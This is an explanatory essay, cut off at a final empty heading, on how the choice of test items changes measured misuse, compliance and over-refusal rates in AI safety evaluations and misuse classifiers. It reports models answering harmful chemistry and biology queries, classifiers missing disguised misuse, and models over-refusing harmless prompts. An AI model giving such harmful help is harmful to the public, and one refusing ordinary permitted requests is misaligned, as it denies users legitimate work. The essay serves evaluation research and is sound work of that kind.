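# How the choice of test items affects measured misuse rates in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

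## What a misuse rate is and how its test items are chosen

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can, or will, give meaningful help with serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and governments and independent researchers run their own. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of harmful requests the model answers or the share of questions about dangerous biology it gets right. Each question, request or task in the test is called an item, and the same model can get very different rates on different sets of items. According to OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model broke the company's harassment policy in 17.8% of its answers to deliberately difficult prompts, and in an estimated 0.056% of conversation turns on a sample resembling ordinary traffic. The difference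 between these rates comes largely from the choice of items.

The phrase "misuse rate" can refer to three quantities. A harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A knowledge or skill score measures a model's capability as the share of questions or tasks in a dangerous field that it gets right. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, so measuring it requires a trial in which some human participants work without the model.

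*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes biology tests of all three. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) includes expert-written multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to laboratory work, with items on troubleshooting risky virology methods and human experts' scores for comparison. BioTIER itself, a set of 542 prompts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures only whether a model answers. Uplift trials are rarer because they are slow and expensive and raise ethical problems.

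### How often a model complies, and how bad the answers are

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for evaluating models that may know a great deal about nerve agents but refuse to discuss them, or refuse nearly all requests but answer the few they accept in alarming detail. It applies the framework to twelve commercial models in chemistry and biology, and gives each a profile instead of a single score. The knowledge entry comes from 3,773 four-choice questions, weighted by difficulty using item response theory (a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of items and the level of models together). The defence entry is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the model resists an automated attacker over five rounds, and the harm entry is a pair of numbers.

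One number in the pair is the non-compliance rate, RR: the share of 200 harm queries that end without a compliant answer. The other is the conditional severity, H_cond. To get it, a second AI model acts as judge and scores each compliant answer from 0 to 100 for completeness, practicability, the accessibility of the resources it calls for, and how far it goes beyond public sources; H_cond is the average. Because H_cond covers only the answers a model chose to give, a reader who sees it alone cannot tell a model that almost never complies from one that almost always does. A reader who sees only RR has no idea what the answers contained. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, EH:

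EH = (1 − RR) × H_cond

Expected harm is the share of queries that the model answered times the average severity of those answers. Averaging severity over all the queries, with a zero for each unanswered one, gives the same result. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every query and its answers averaged 69.60 in severity, so its expected harm is also 69.60. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 10.5% of the queries unanswered, but its answers averaged 77.07, so its expected harm is 68.98. The two expected-harm scores are almost equal even though the models behave quite differently, which is the argument for reporting both factors. An attacker who can rephrase a request and try again probably loses little from a 10% refusal rate and gains from the more severe answers.

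A misuse rate can also miss changes in how severe the failures are. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a 2025 paper on safety training, graders sorted models' answers into four levels of harm. Models trained to give a safe partial answer failed less often than models trained to refuse, and their remaining failures were milder.

Jin and colleagues note that expected harm is a true average only if the judge's points rise evenly with severity, and that it is measured in points per query, which are not tied to the probability of real harm. On a sample that three human experts also scored, the judge's harm scores were 18.4 points higher than theirs, so the framework is better for ranking models than for making absolute claims about harm. RR also combines written refusals with blank responses. Claude Opus 4.5 withheld answers to 23% of the queries, the most of any model, but it refused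 only 3.5% in writing. The other 19.5% came back blank, probably because of a filter outside the model. Scoring the blanks as though the model had answered raises its expected harm from 58.27, the lowest of the twelve models, to 73.02.

The queries matter at least as much. The twelve models answered between 77% and 100% of them, but these rates are less alarming given that the queries came from a laboratory-safety benchmark, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, and WMDP. Of the 200 queries, 71 concern chemical safety. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase their refusals, used requests from categories such as violent crime and found compliance of 21% overall, with a range from 8% to 38% across models. GPT-4o, which was in both studies, gave compliant text on 99.5% of the FUSE queries and at most 38% of the requests in the other set. The two teams scored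 answers differently, which may explain part of the gap, but I would not expect scoring alone to produce one that large.

### From threat model to score

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) at the security-evaluation company Pattern Labs start with the decision that the test should inform. They then develop a threat model, an account of who might do harm, to what target and by what means. From this they derive the capability that would make a critical difference to the attacker, and the threshold at which it becomes dangerous. In their worked example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that could help software developers attack the infrastructure they work for. The critical capability is moving from one machine to another inside the network, and the threshold is code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time. The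 threat model already affects which items are chosen. Because insiders know their own network, the test needs no items on scouting it from outside, so the score will not reflect a model's skill at scouting.

Writers then produce candidate items. For BioTIER, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote every prompt by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of expert review. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, used a less laborious method for their industry consortium. Experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, such as "make a bomb", and templates turned these into 43,090 prompts, or about 59 for each fragment, so the set has far less variety than 43,090 separately written prompts would have. The team also kept only clear-cut prompts whose danger does not depend on context, and left out specialist terms so that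 they could publish the set. Both choices are reasonable, but they favour requests that a model can easily recognise as harmful. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may not closely resemble real use.

Filtering by experts removes items that are unclear or off the subject. Filtering by a reference model, whose answers decide which items enter the test, can determine the measured rate in advance. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), a study of where refusal behaviour is located inside a model, kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart without safety training answered. The safety-trained model therefore starts with a refusal rate of 100% on those prompts. This suits the study, which was designed to disturb parts of the model and observe refusals disappearing, but the 100% does not estimate how often the model refuses harmful requests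 in general.

Designers may also discard easy items, or replace a whole set once it has become easy. OpenAI did this with the difficult prompts behind GPT-5.5's harassment figure, building the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. It warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* still reports results on these benchmarks.

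Most tests also need control items for comparison. BioTIER has 398 prompts that models should refuse for general users and 144 harmless ones that they should answer. The harmless prompts yield an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, and they expose a model that scores well by refusing everything. In a test of over-refusal, the unsafe prompts are the controls. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) includes 240 unsafe prompts among its 580, purely to check that the models work properly. The choice of control items also affects results. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared five models on two sets of harmless prompts and found that several refused substantially more on the set with alarming vocabulary (e.g. "How do I kill a Python process?").

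The last step is scoring. Gekker and colleagues note that a model can get the same mark on a multiple-choice question by guessing, by elimination or by understanding, and that a model that carries out 90% of a procedure correctly but makes a mistake at the end may get no credit. Compliance tests also need a rule for what counts as an answer. The FUSE filter checks the first 500 characters of a reply for stock refusal phrases, and a reply that opens with one counts as a refusal regardless of what follows.

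### Difficulty and severity

A hard item is one that many models, or one chosen reference model, handle badly. Severity, by contrast, is how great the harm would be if the request succeeded. A request for help with killing thousands of people is extremely severe but may be among the easiest items in a compliance test, because every model refuses it. Consistent with this, models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes and 92% of those about sex-related crimes, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. Adding more violent-crime requests to such a set makes it look more serious but lowers the compliance rate.

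The difficulty a person faces in carrying out a harm is also distinct from the harm's severity. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be. Marshall and colleagues label each prompt's risk tier separately from the skill of the person who would presumably send it.

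The meaning of "hard" also depends on the test. Hard items raise the reported figure in a compliance test, where handling an item badly means answering it, and lower it in a knowledge test, where it means getting the item wrong.

| Items that designers favour | Reported figure | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that models often answer | Harmful compliance rate | Rises |
| Severe requests that all models refuse | Harmful compliance rate | Falls |
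| Questions that models often get wrong | Knowledge or skill score | Falls |
| Tasks that people fail with or without a model | Uplift | Moves towards zero |

Hard items make a model look more dangerous in a compliance test and less dangerous in a knowledge test. The FUSE question bank is a modest example of the effect in knowledge tests. Only 304 of its 3,773 questions deal with specific hazards, and the rest cover prerequisite science. When Jin and colleagues scored twelve models on only those 304 questions, accuracy fell for eleven of them, by up to 7.3 percentage points, though the models' ranking barely changed.

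The choice of task can determine whether an uplift trial finds an effect. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on completing a multi-step workflow. Chatbots may help least with physical work, but Marshall and colleagues note that the trial also had little power to detect a difference because most participants in both arms failed to finish the workflow. They also note signs of uplift on individual steps.

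### Why designers choose hard items

A test is saturated when current models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. In a small cybersecurity pilot, Jin and colleagues gave three models 75 public multiple-choice questions, and all three scored above 98%, though their defence scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2. OpenAI gives saturation of its earlier evaluations as the reason for its harder set.

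Testers also choose items that are known to cause failures because this leaves them with less to grade. If a model fails once in 2,000 ordinary conversations, a tester has to grade about 200,000 of them to collect a hundred failures, while a few hundred items chosen this way will produce as many. Some testers also want to find the worst case rather than the average. Gekker and colleagues stress that missing a dangerous capability can lead to a decision with serious consequences, but they add that an overly strict test causes needless restrictions and loses credibility. They generally prefer items of varied difficulty, including some below the danger threshold, so that testers can see a model's progress before it crosses that threshold.

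Current practice is far from this. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for predefined, known risks, 89% use a fixed set of data and 68% consist of isolated single exchanges. For 79%, the main or only result is a rate based on a binary outcome such as pass or fail. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and the designers of only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Most published rates therefore give a violent threat and a mildly improper remark the same weight.

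Yu and colleagues recommend calling such a result an observed frequency, not a probability, and combining it with estimates of how common each kind of request is in real use. When they did this as an illustration, the estimated risks of systems with similar benchmark scores differed by an order of magnitude. They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment, since no test covers everything. That is reasonable for a set of easy, familiar prompts, but when designers assemble a set from a model's known failures, the failure rate in ordinary use can be far below the benchmark figure, as it was for GPT-5.5.

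## How choosing hard or extreme items shifts a rate

Suppose that the requests a model receives fall into several kinds, and that it fails on each kind at a particular rate, where failing means giving harmful help. Its overall misuse rate is the average of these failure rates, weighted by how common each kind is. If w is a kind's share of all requests and f is the failure rate on that kind, the overall rate R is

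R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

The same formula gives a model's rate on a test, except that the designers set the weights by choosing how many items of each kind to include. Picking hard items puts more weight on the kinds of request where the model fails often, which raises the overall rate even though the failure rate for each kind stays the same.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A model might fail on 0.01% of ordinary requests, 1% of borderline requests and 20% of hard requests. If these make up 98.9%, 1% and 0.1% of usage, ordinary requests contribute about 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, borderline ones another 0.01 and hard ones 0.02. The overall rate is therefore about 0.04%, or one failure in 2,500 requests. On a test that is half borderline and half hard items, the same model fails 10.5% of the time, a rate about 260 times higher. A gap of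 this size is realistic, since GPT-5.5's two harassment figures differed by a factor of about 320.

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of the rates that go into it, so designers could get any figure from 0.01% to 20% for this one model by changing the mix of items. For the same reason, adding severe requests that every model refuses lowers a compliance rate. Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on how answers are elicited, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling of items as well as on the model, and that changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

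A hard test set can also miss a large problem. The test in the example contains no ordinary requests, so if the model's failure rate on those rose from 0.01% to 1%, its failure rate in usage would rise about 25-fold, to 1%, but its test score would still be 10.5%. Kaur makes a similar point about perfect scores. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its failure rate on prompts drawn the same way is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, but this puts no upper limit on its failure rate in usage, because the failures could all be on requests that the test hardly covers. To get an upper limit, a tester has to assume some link between the test and usage.

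### Comparing two models on a hard set

A developer might accept that the measured rate is inflated and use the test only to see whether a new model is better than the old one. The weights can distort this comparison too, for example if the new model halves the failures on hard requests but doubles them on borderline ones.

| Kind of request | Share of usage | Share of test | First model's failure rate | Second model's failure rate |
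|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Borderline | 1% | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| **Overall, in usage** | | | **0.04%** | **0.04%** |
| **Overall, on the test** | | | **10.5%** | **6%** |

The test score improves from 10.5% to 6%, but the rate in usage stays at 0.04% because the gain on hard requests and the loss on borderline ones are each 0.01 percentage points and cancel out. Borderline requests are ten times as common as hard ones in usage but equally common in the test, so the test gives them far too little relative weight. If the second model had tripled its borderline failures instead, the test score would still have improved, to 6.5%, while the rate in usage would have risen by a quarter. A developer can correct for this by reweighting, but needs the failure rate for each kind of request as well as the overall score.

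Some evidence suggests that hard sets mislead about change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one OpenAI model to the next. Prompts chosen because earlier models had failed them predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong weights would produce this result, but other flaws in the prompts would too.

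### Regression to the mean

The example assumed that the hard items in the test are typical of hard requests in usage. This is doubtful if designers keep an item because a reference model failed it once. Models usually vary their answers to the same prompt, so an item that the reference model fails only 2% of the time will occasionally get into the set. The model will probably pass that item on the next run. Its failure rate on the set therefore drops on a rerun even though the model hasn't changed, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

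The rate on the rerun follows from how the items got in. An item enters the set with probability p and, once it is in, the model fails it again with probability p. The expected failure rate on the rerun is the chance of failing twice divided by the chance of failing once:

expected rate on rerun = E[p²] / E[p]

where E stands for the average over all the items in the original pool.

Suppose a reference model has a 2% chance of failing each item in one half of a 1,000-item pool and an 18% chance of failing each item in the other half. On the first run it fails about 10 of the easier items and 90 of the harder ones, or 10% of the pool, and these 100 items become the test. On a rerun it should fail an average of 0.2 of the 10 and 16.2 of the 90, or 16.4% of the test. Its failure rate on these items drops from 100% to 16.4% even though the model hasn't changed, and a developer who had adjusted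 something between the two runs could easily credit the adjustment for the drop.

The rerun figure is still well above 10%, because most of the items came from the harder half of the pool. If a second model also fails 10% of the pool, but its weaknesses are unrelated to the reference model's, the kept items are no harder than usual for it, and it fails 10% of them. It then looks about 40% safer than the reference model, although the two are equally safe. Two models from the same company probably share many weaknesses, which would put the second between 10% and 16.4%. For the same reason, a new OpenAI model should do somewhat better on the company's harassment set than the models whose failures went into it, even if it is no safer than they are.

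This handicap also appears in experiments. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that a model almost always fell in the ranking when it had been used to help filter the test set.

Designers can reduce the role of luck by running each item many times before they choose, but the selection still puts the reference model at a disadvantage. In the limiting case, a model gives the same answer to an item every time, so p is either 0 or 1 for every item and E[p²] equals E[p]. The reference model then fails all of the kept items on every run, while the model with unrelated weaknesses fails 10% of them.

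The effect is smaller when designers choose items from the middle of the range. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of self-improvement in AI models, estimated solve rates for 10,999 mathematics problems from eight attempts at each, and kept the 1,163 problems closest to the middle of a band from 25% to 75%. When the researchers measured the kept problems again with 128 attempts each, the average solve rate rose only from 52.2% to 55.2%, although many individual problems turned out to be further from the middle than they first appeared. The average probably moved so little because the filter removed both very easy and very hard problems, so good and bad luck roughly balanced. When a filter keeps only failures, good luck doesn't offset the bad luck, so the average shifts more.

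### Why defective items collect in hard sets

Some items count as failures because the item or its grading is flawed. A harmless prompt may be labelled as harmful, so a model that sensibly answers it loses the point. An answer key may be wrong, or an automated grader may mistake a general explanation for working instructions. Filtering by score alone does not separate these items from hard ones.

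Suppose that 100 items in a pool of 10,000 are defective in this way, so that every reasonable answer counts as a failure, and that a model fails 1% of the sound items. A hard set built from the items the model fails would contain all 100 defective items and about 99 sound ones. Defective items would make up about half of that set, compared with 1% of the pool, so a model that never did anything harmful would still fail about half of it. The problem gets worse as models become safer. If the model fails only 0.1% of the sound items, the hard set contains about ten sound items and the same 100 defective ones, which then make up 91% of it.

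Errors in the other direction do not cancel this out. When a grader misses a harmful answer, as the FUSE filter can, the item counts as passed, and the designers discard it along with thousands of items that the model really did pass.

Repeated runs reduce regression to the mean but make this problem worse. If designers keep only the items that a model fails twice, they drop most of the sound items it failed by chance and keep all the defective ones. With a 1% chance of failure on every sound item in each run, about one sound item would remain after two runs, alongside 100 defective ones. Designers who select on repeated failure therefore have more reason to check the remaining items by hand.

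In a knowledge test, a wrong answer key lowers the score, and models that know the subject better disagree with the key more reliably. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes earlier dataset-cleaning methods that flag an item as a possible error when a model is confident of an answer that the key marks wrong. Designers of a hard set use much the same signal to select items when they look for ones that strong models get wrong.

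Audits of existing tests have found such defects. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), correcting a deliberately difficult exam raised models' accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a category of ten "harmful" prompts, only one of which clearly called for a violation of OpenAI's policy. Ambiguous items are a related problem. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models left items on which human annotators agreed less, and they could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

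### Spectrum bias in medical tests and misuse classifiers

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called spectrum bias, for decades. A diagnostic test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Both can depend on which patients are in the study, so a study whose patients are unlike those in practice can give misleading figures. According to UCSF's textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, spectrum bias often arises when researchers recruit sick and well people separately. They then tend to get people whose condition is more clear-cut than that of the patients a doctor has to diagnose.

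*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) evaluates a dipstick test for urinary infection. Clinicians at an emergency department and walk-in clinic estimated each patient's chance of infection before seeing the dipstick result, and a laboratory culture then determined who was infected. The dipstick's sensitivity was 92% among the 107 patients with an estimated chance above 50%. It was 56% among the other 259, though with a very wide confidence interval, from 3% to 79%. A study that recruited only people with obvious symptoms would have reported a high sensitivity.

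The most extreme design compares severe cases with healthy volunteers. Severe cases are easier to detect, which raises sensitivity, and healthy people produce fewer false positives, which raises specificity. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) examined 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses and found that studies with this design had diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of the same test in an ordinary group of patients. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. If the gain is split evenly between sensitivity and specificity, a test with 80% of each would appear to have about 90% of each.

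The factor of 4.9 is very uncertain. It comes from five studies in two meta-analyses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, which includes 1, or no effect. The overestimate was severe for a laboratory test for a bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire on alcohol abuse. The broader literature supports the direction of the effect. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case-control designs and disease severity affect accuracy, generally sensitivity more than specificity.

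Some recent meta-analyses do not show the expected pattern. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out four studies whose controls were never suspected of having the disease made no material difference to the results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* reported a lower odds ratio in studies with healthy controls than in studies whose controls had other diseases (111 versus 423). Such comparisons involve few studies, which may differ in more than their choice of patients.

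Directly varying severity in an experiment avoids this difficulty. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reviews research on whether police officers can tell that someone has taken drugs, and describes one such experiment. Researchers gave people the same drug at different doses, and the officers were less accurate at the lower dose for every drug tested this way. The accuracy figures the researchers highlighted came from doses three and six times the usual prescription level.

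A misuse classifier, a program that screens requests or answers for signs of misuse, does much the same job as a diagnostic test. Blatant requests for help with an attack are like severe cases of a disease, and plainly innocent requests, such as one for a recipe, are like healthy volunteers. Both are extreme items, so easy that nearly every classifier gets them right. A test made up only of such items makes a classifier look better than it is, whereas a set of hard items makes a model look worse.

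Suppose a classifier catches 99% of blatant misuse and 60% of veiled misuse. It wrongly flags 0.1% of plainly innocent requests and 10% of innocent ones that resemble misuse, such as a virologist's question about growing a pathogen. On a test with only blatant misuse and plainly innocent requests, its sensitivity is 99% and its false-alarm rate is 0.1%. If half of misuse in actual use is veiled and 2% of innocent requests resemble misuse, sensitivity falls to about 80% and the false-alarm rate triples to 0.3%.

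These errors also change how likely a flag is to be genuine. If one request in 10,000 is misuse, the test figures suggest that about one flag in 11 is genuine, but in usage it is about one in 38. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) calls any difference in accuracy between groups of patients a spectrum effect, and calls it a bias only when the difference also affects the probability of disease after a given result. By that standard the classifier example shows bias, and the people who review flags will see over three times as many false alarms for each genuine case as the test led them to expect.

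*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) handles half of this problem well. It measures classifiers' detection rates separately for direct and disguised harmful prompts, so readers can see when a classifier catches the direct ones but misses the disguised ones. But it measures false positives on prompts that are neither harmful nor adversarial. Unless many of those prompts closely resemble harmful ones, the measured rate will understate how often a classifier would wrongly flag traffic from, say, a biology department.

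### What hard sets are good for

Hard sets save graders' work and also let testers compare models with far fewer prompts. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 4,670 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. The standard formula behind such figures gives about 200 prompts for a fall from 20% to 10%, and about 118,000 for a fall from 0.04% to 0.02%. Two fairly safe models will usually both have few or no failures on 500 easy items, but a tester may well be able to rank them on 500 hard ones, at least for that kind of request and provided that neither was the reference model.

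The advantage depends on how well the items separate safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur illustrates this with a hypothetical attack campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign would then raise the odds that the model is acceptable ninefold. Fixed prompts that draw harmful answers from an unsafe model once in 1,000 tries, and from an acceptable model half as often, would need about 4,400 harmless answers in a row to provide as much evidence. If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both models, its failure would provide no evidence. Similarly, a hard item that every model fails is useless for ranking them. Kaur also warns that a campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, since each prompt builds on the answers to earlier ones.

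Hard sets can also uncover failures that a sample of ordinary usage would miss. Williams and colleagues, who advocate testing on representative traffic, point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They consider stress tests crucial for such risks.

A hard set measures a conditional rate, which is how often the model gives harmful help when someone sends requests like those in the set. The rate is valid for those requests, much as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that an accuracy figure from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. It may even be the most useful rate for a decision about misuse, because attackers do not choose their requests at random from ordinary traffic. They repeat and vary whatever works, so hard requests probably make up far more of their traffic than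 the 0.1% in the example. Kaur similarly argues that benchmarks of adversarial prompts could be far from ordinary use and still close to real attacks. Checking this would require a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none that is publicly available.

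## Experiments that change the items and keep the models

Arithmetic can show how much the choice of items could change a misuse rate. Researchers can measure how much it does in practice by scoring the same models on two or more sets of items. If one model looks safer than another on the first set but less safe on the second, the reversal must come from the items, the scoring or chance, because the models have not changed.

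An experiment that changes the items has to score every set in the same way, because scoring alone can change the results greatly. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored one model twice on the same civics questions. The model got 20.8% when their software searched its free-form replies for an answer letter, and 93.9% when they told it to write its final answer in a fixed format.

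A new set of items can move every model's score by a similar amount or change how the models rank. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) calls these the uniform and differential components of an effect.

### The AFLite experiments

The study by Phang and colleagues is an early and unusually thorough example of this design. It used AFLite, a 2020 algorithm that removes items that are easy for a reference model. The researchers first gave the reference model a little training on the task, then used it to turn each item into a list of numbers representing its content. They trained many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and tested how well they predicted the answers to other items. The algorithm removed an item when more than a set share of the classifiers got it right, and repeated the process on the remaining items until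 a round removed very few.

Phang and colleagues used 18 reference models to filter four sets of language-understanding questions. Two of the sets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and two contain multiple-choice questions that need common sense. They then trained all 18 models fully and scored each one on every filtered set.

Filtering greatly lowered scores across all models. On one sentence set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered using the strongest model. The models' ranking also depended on the filter. Strong filters badly distorted the ranking on the sentence sets, but on the common-sense sets the stronger models still tended to rank higher, though their exact order varied.

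Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. After strong filtering, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on the sentence questions, so neighbours in the ranking were roughly 0.6 percentage points apart on average. If 1,000 questions remain, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could reorder much of the list.

When the filter used the models' own pretrained base, the general-purpose model that researchers start from before training on a task, all but the weakest fell several places in the ranking and none rose. Noise does not explain this, because chance would have moved some of them up. The tested model came from a separate training run, so the handicap remains after any regression to the mean.

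The same handicap seems to appear when people write the items. Annotators wrote the questions in the ANLI dataset to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the second and third rounds, scored markedly below chance on the questions from those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. This evidence is more limited, because only two of the tested models had been targets.

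None of these were safety tests. The models had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and most were text classifiers, which, unlike a chatbot, need training for each task.

### Filtering with current models

Designers still filter test items with a single model. *SABRE* (2026), a method for building tests for models that read images, keeps only the items that one chosen model gets wrong, then requires people to check that those items are valid. *ArenaBencher* (2025) warns that items tuned against one model can be trivial for others, which makes rankings unstable, and proposes using several models instead.

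Huang and colleagues tested a filter of this second kind on recent models. They started with 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. Filtering with all seven models cannot change their ranking, because it removes only questions that all of them answered correctly, so each model loses the same number of correct answers. The informative test is to filter with six models and then score the seventh. The table shows the results for six of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

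| Model | All questions | Filtered without this model | Filtered with this model | Questions only this model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 17 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 63 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% | 191 |

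Huang and colleagues report that filtering the questions left the models' ranking the same everywhere, but their figures show one exception. Nemotron led Gemma 3 by 0.8 points on all the questions and trailed it by 0.2 points after filtering, a difference small enough to be chance.

Taking part in the filtering lowered a model's score by about 1 to 6 points, because adding a model to the filter brings in the questions that only that model fails. Llama-3.3-70B had 191 such questions, so it lost the most. This effect can change comparisons with models outside the filter. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not part of the filter, was 1.9 points behind gemma-4-31B on the full set but tied with it on the published set, where only gemma had this disadvantage.

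These results are much milder than AFLite's, but the filter was milder too. It kept 64% of the questions and left every score well above the 25% that guessing would give. It also used seven models, so no single model's weaknesses dominated the selection. The difficulty did not last, and within six weeks 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above the best of the original seven. As with AFLite, the questions test ordinary knowledge and are unrelated to safety.

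Some safety tests filter in the opposite direction. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, kept a harmful question only if at least two of five models refused it. This cut 3,350 candidates to 1,935. The rule would have removed any question that nearly every model answered, whether the question was harmless or the models shared a serious failure. Filtering like this probably makes models look safer on the plain questions.

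### One model before and after training

The clearest reversal on safety items comes from Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They asked whether fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) makes a model less safe even when the training data are harmless. They fine-tuned four small open models on five datasets, with four settings for each model-dataset pair, and tested the models after each of five passes through the data.

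The 1,840 harmful prompts came from four benchmarks. SORRY-Bench supplied 440 prompts in 44 narrow risk categories, and BeaverTails-Eval supplied 700 in 14 broader ones. BeaverTails-Intent supplied 500 that GPT-4o had classified as clearly harmful in intent. The other 200 were the unsafe prompts from XSTest. Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, judged all the answers.

One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, was fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. After the last training pass, its rate of harmful answers was well below its starting rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. A developer who ran only one of these benchmarks would have concluded that mathematics training made the model safer or less safe, depending on which one they chose.

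The pooled rate of harmful answers depends on the mix of benchmarks. Across all 1,840 prompts, the original model gave harmful answers to 5.11%, and the fine-tuned version with the best mathematics score did so for 6.93%. Giving more weight to SORRY-Bench, which makes up 24% of the pool, would shrink the apparent loss of safety.

Chance may account for part of the reversal. At a harmful rate of 5%, a set of 440 prompts produces only about 22 harmful answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 7%. However, the researchers averaged the results over the four training settings, which reduces the noise somewhat. The direction of change over the course of training was also fairly consistent between benchmarks, though they differed on whether the model ended up above or below its starting point.

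### Over-refusal on OR-Bench and XSTest

The choice of control items can also reverse a comparison. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* uses two sets of harmless prompts, one from OR-Bench and one from XSTest. OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless prompts, many close to the border of what a model should refuse. XSTest has 250, which its designers paired with similar unsafe prompts to test whether models react to alarming words or to meaning. The paper's full results contain more striking reversals than its comparison of five models.

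| Model | Over-refusal on OR-Bench | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 1.56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 4.22% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.62% | 11.11% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.44% |

Llama-3-8B refused more than twice as often as Teuken-7B on OR-Bench, but less than half as often on XSTest. Airavata-7B had by far the highest refusal rate of any model on OR-Bench, but 13 other models refused more often on XSTest. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely refused on either, so large differences between models can remain when the items change.

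The reported XSTest refusal rates may be too low. Each corresponds to a whole number of refusals out of 450, the total number of XSTest prompts, but most do not correspond to a whole number out of 250, the number of safe prompts. If the counts cover only refusals of safe prompts, the true rates are 1.8 times as high. This would not change the order of the models on XSTest, but it would affect any claim that a model refuses more on one set than on the other. For example, Llama-2-7B has a reported rate of 10.38% on OR-Bench and 9.78% on XSTest, but its XSTest rate would rise to 17.6%.

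### When the judge causes the difference

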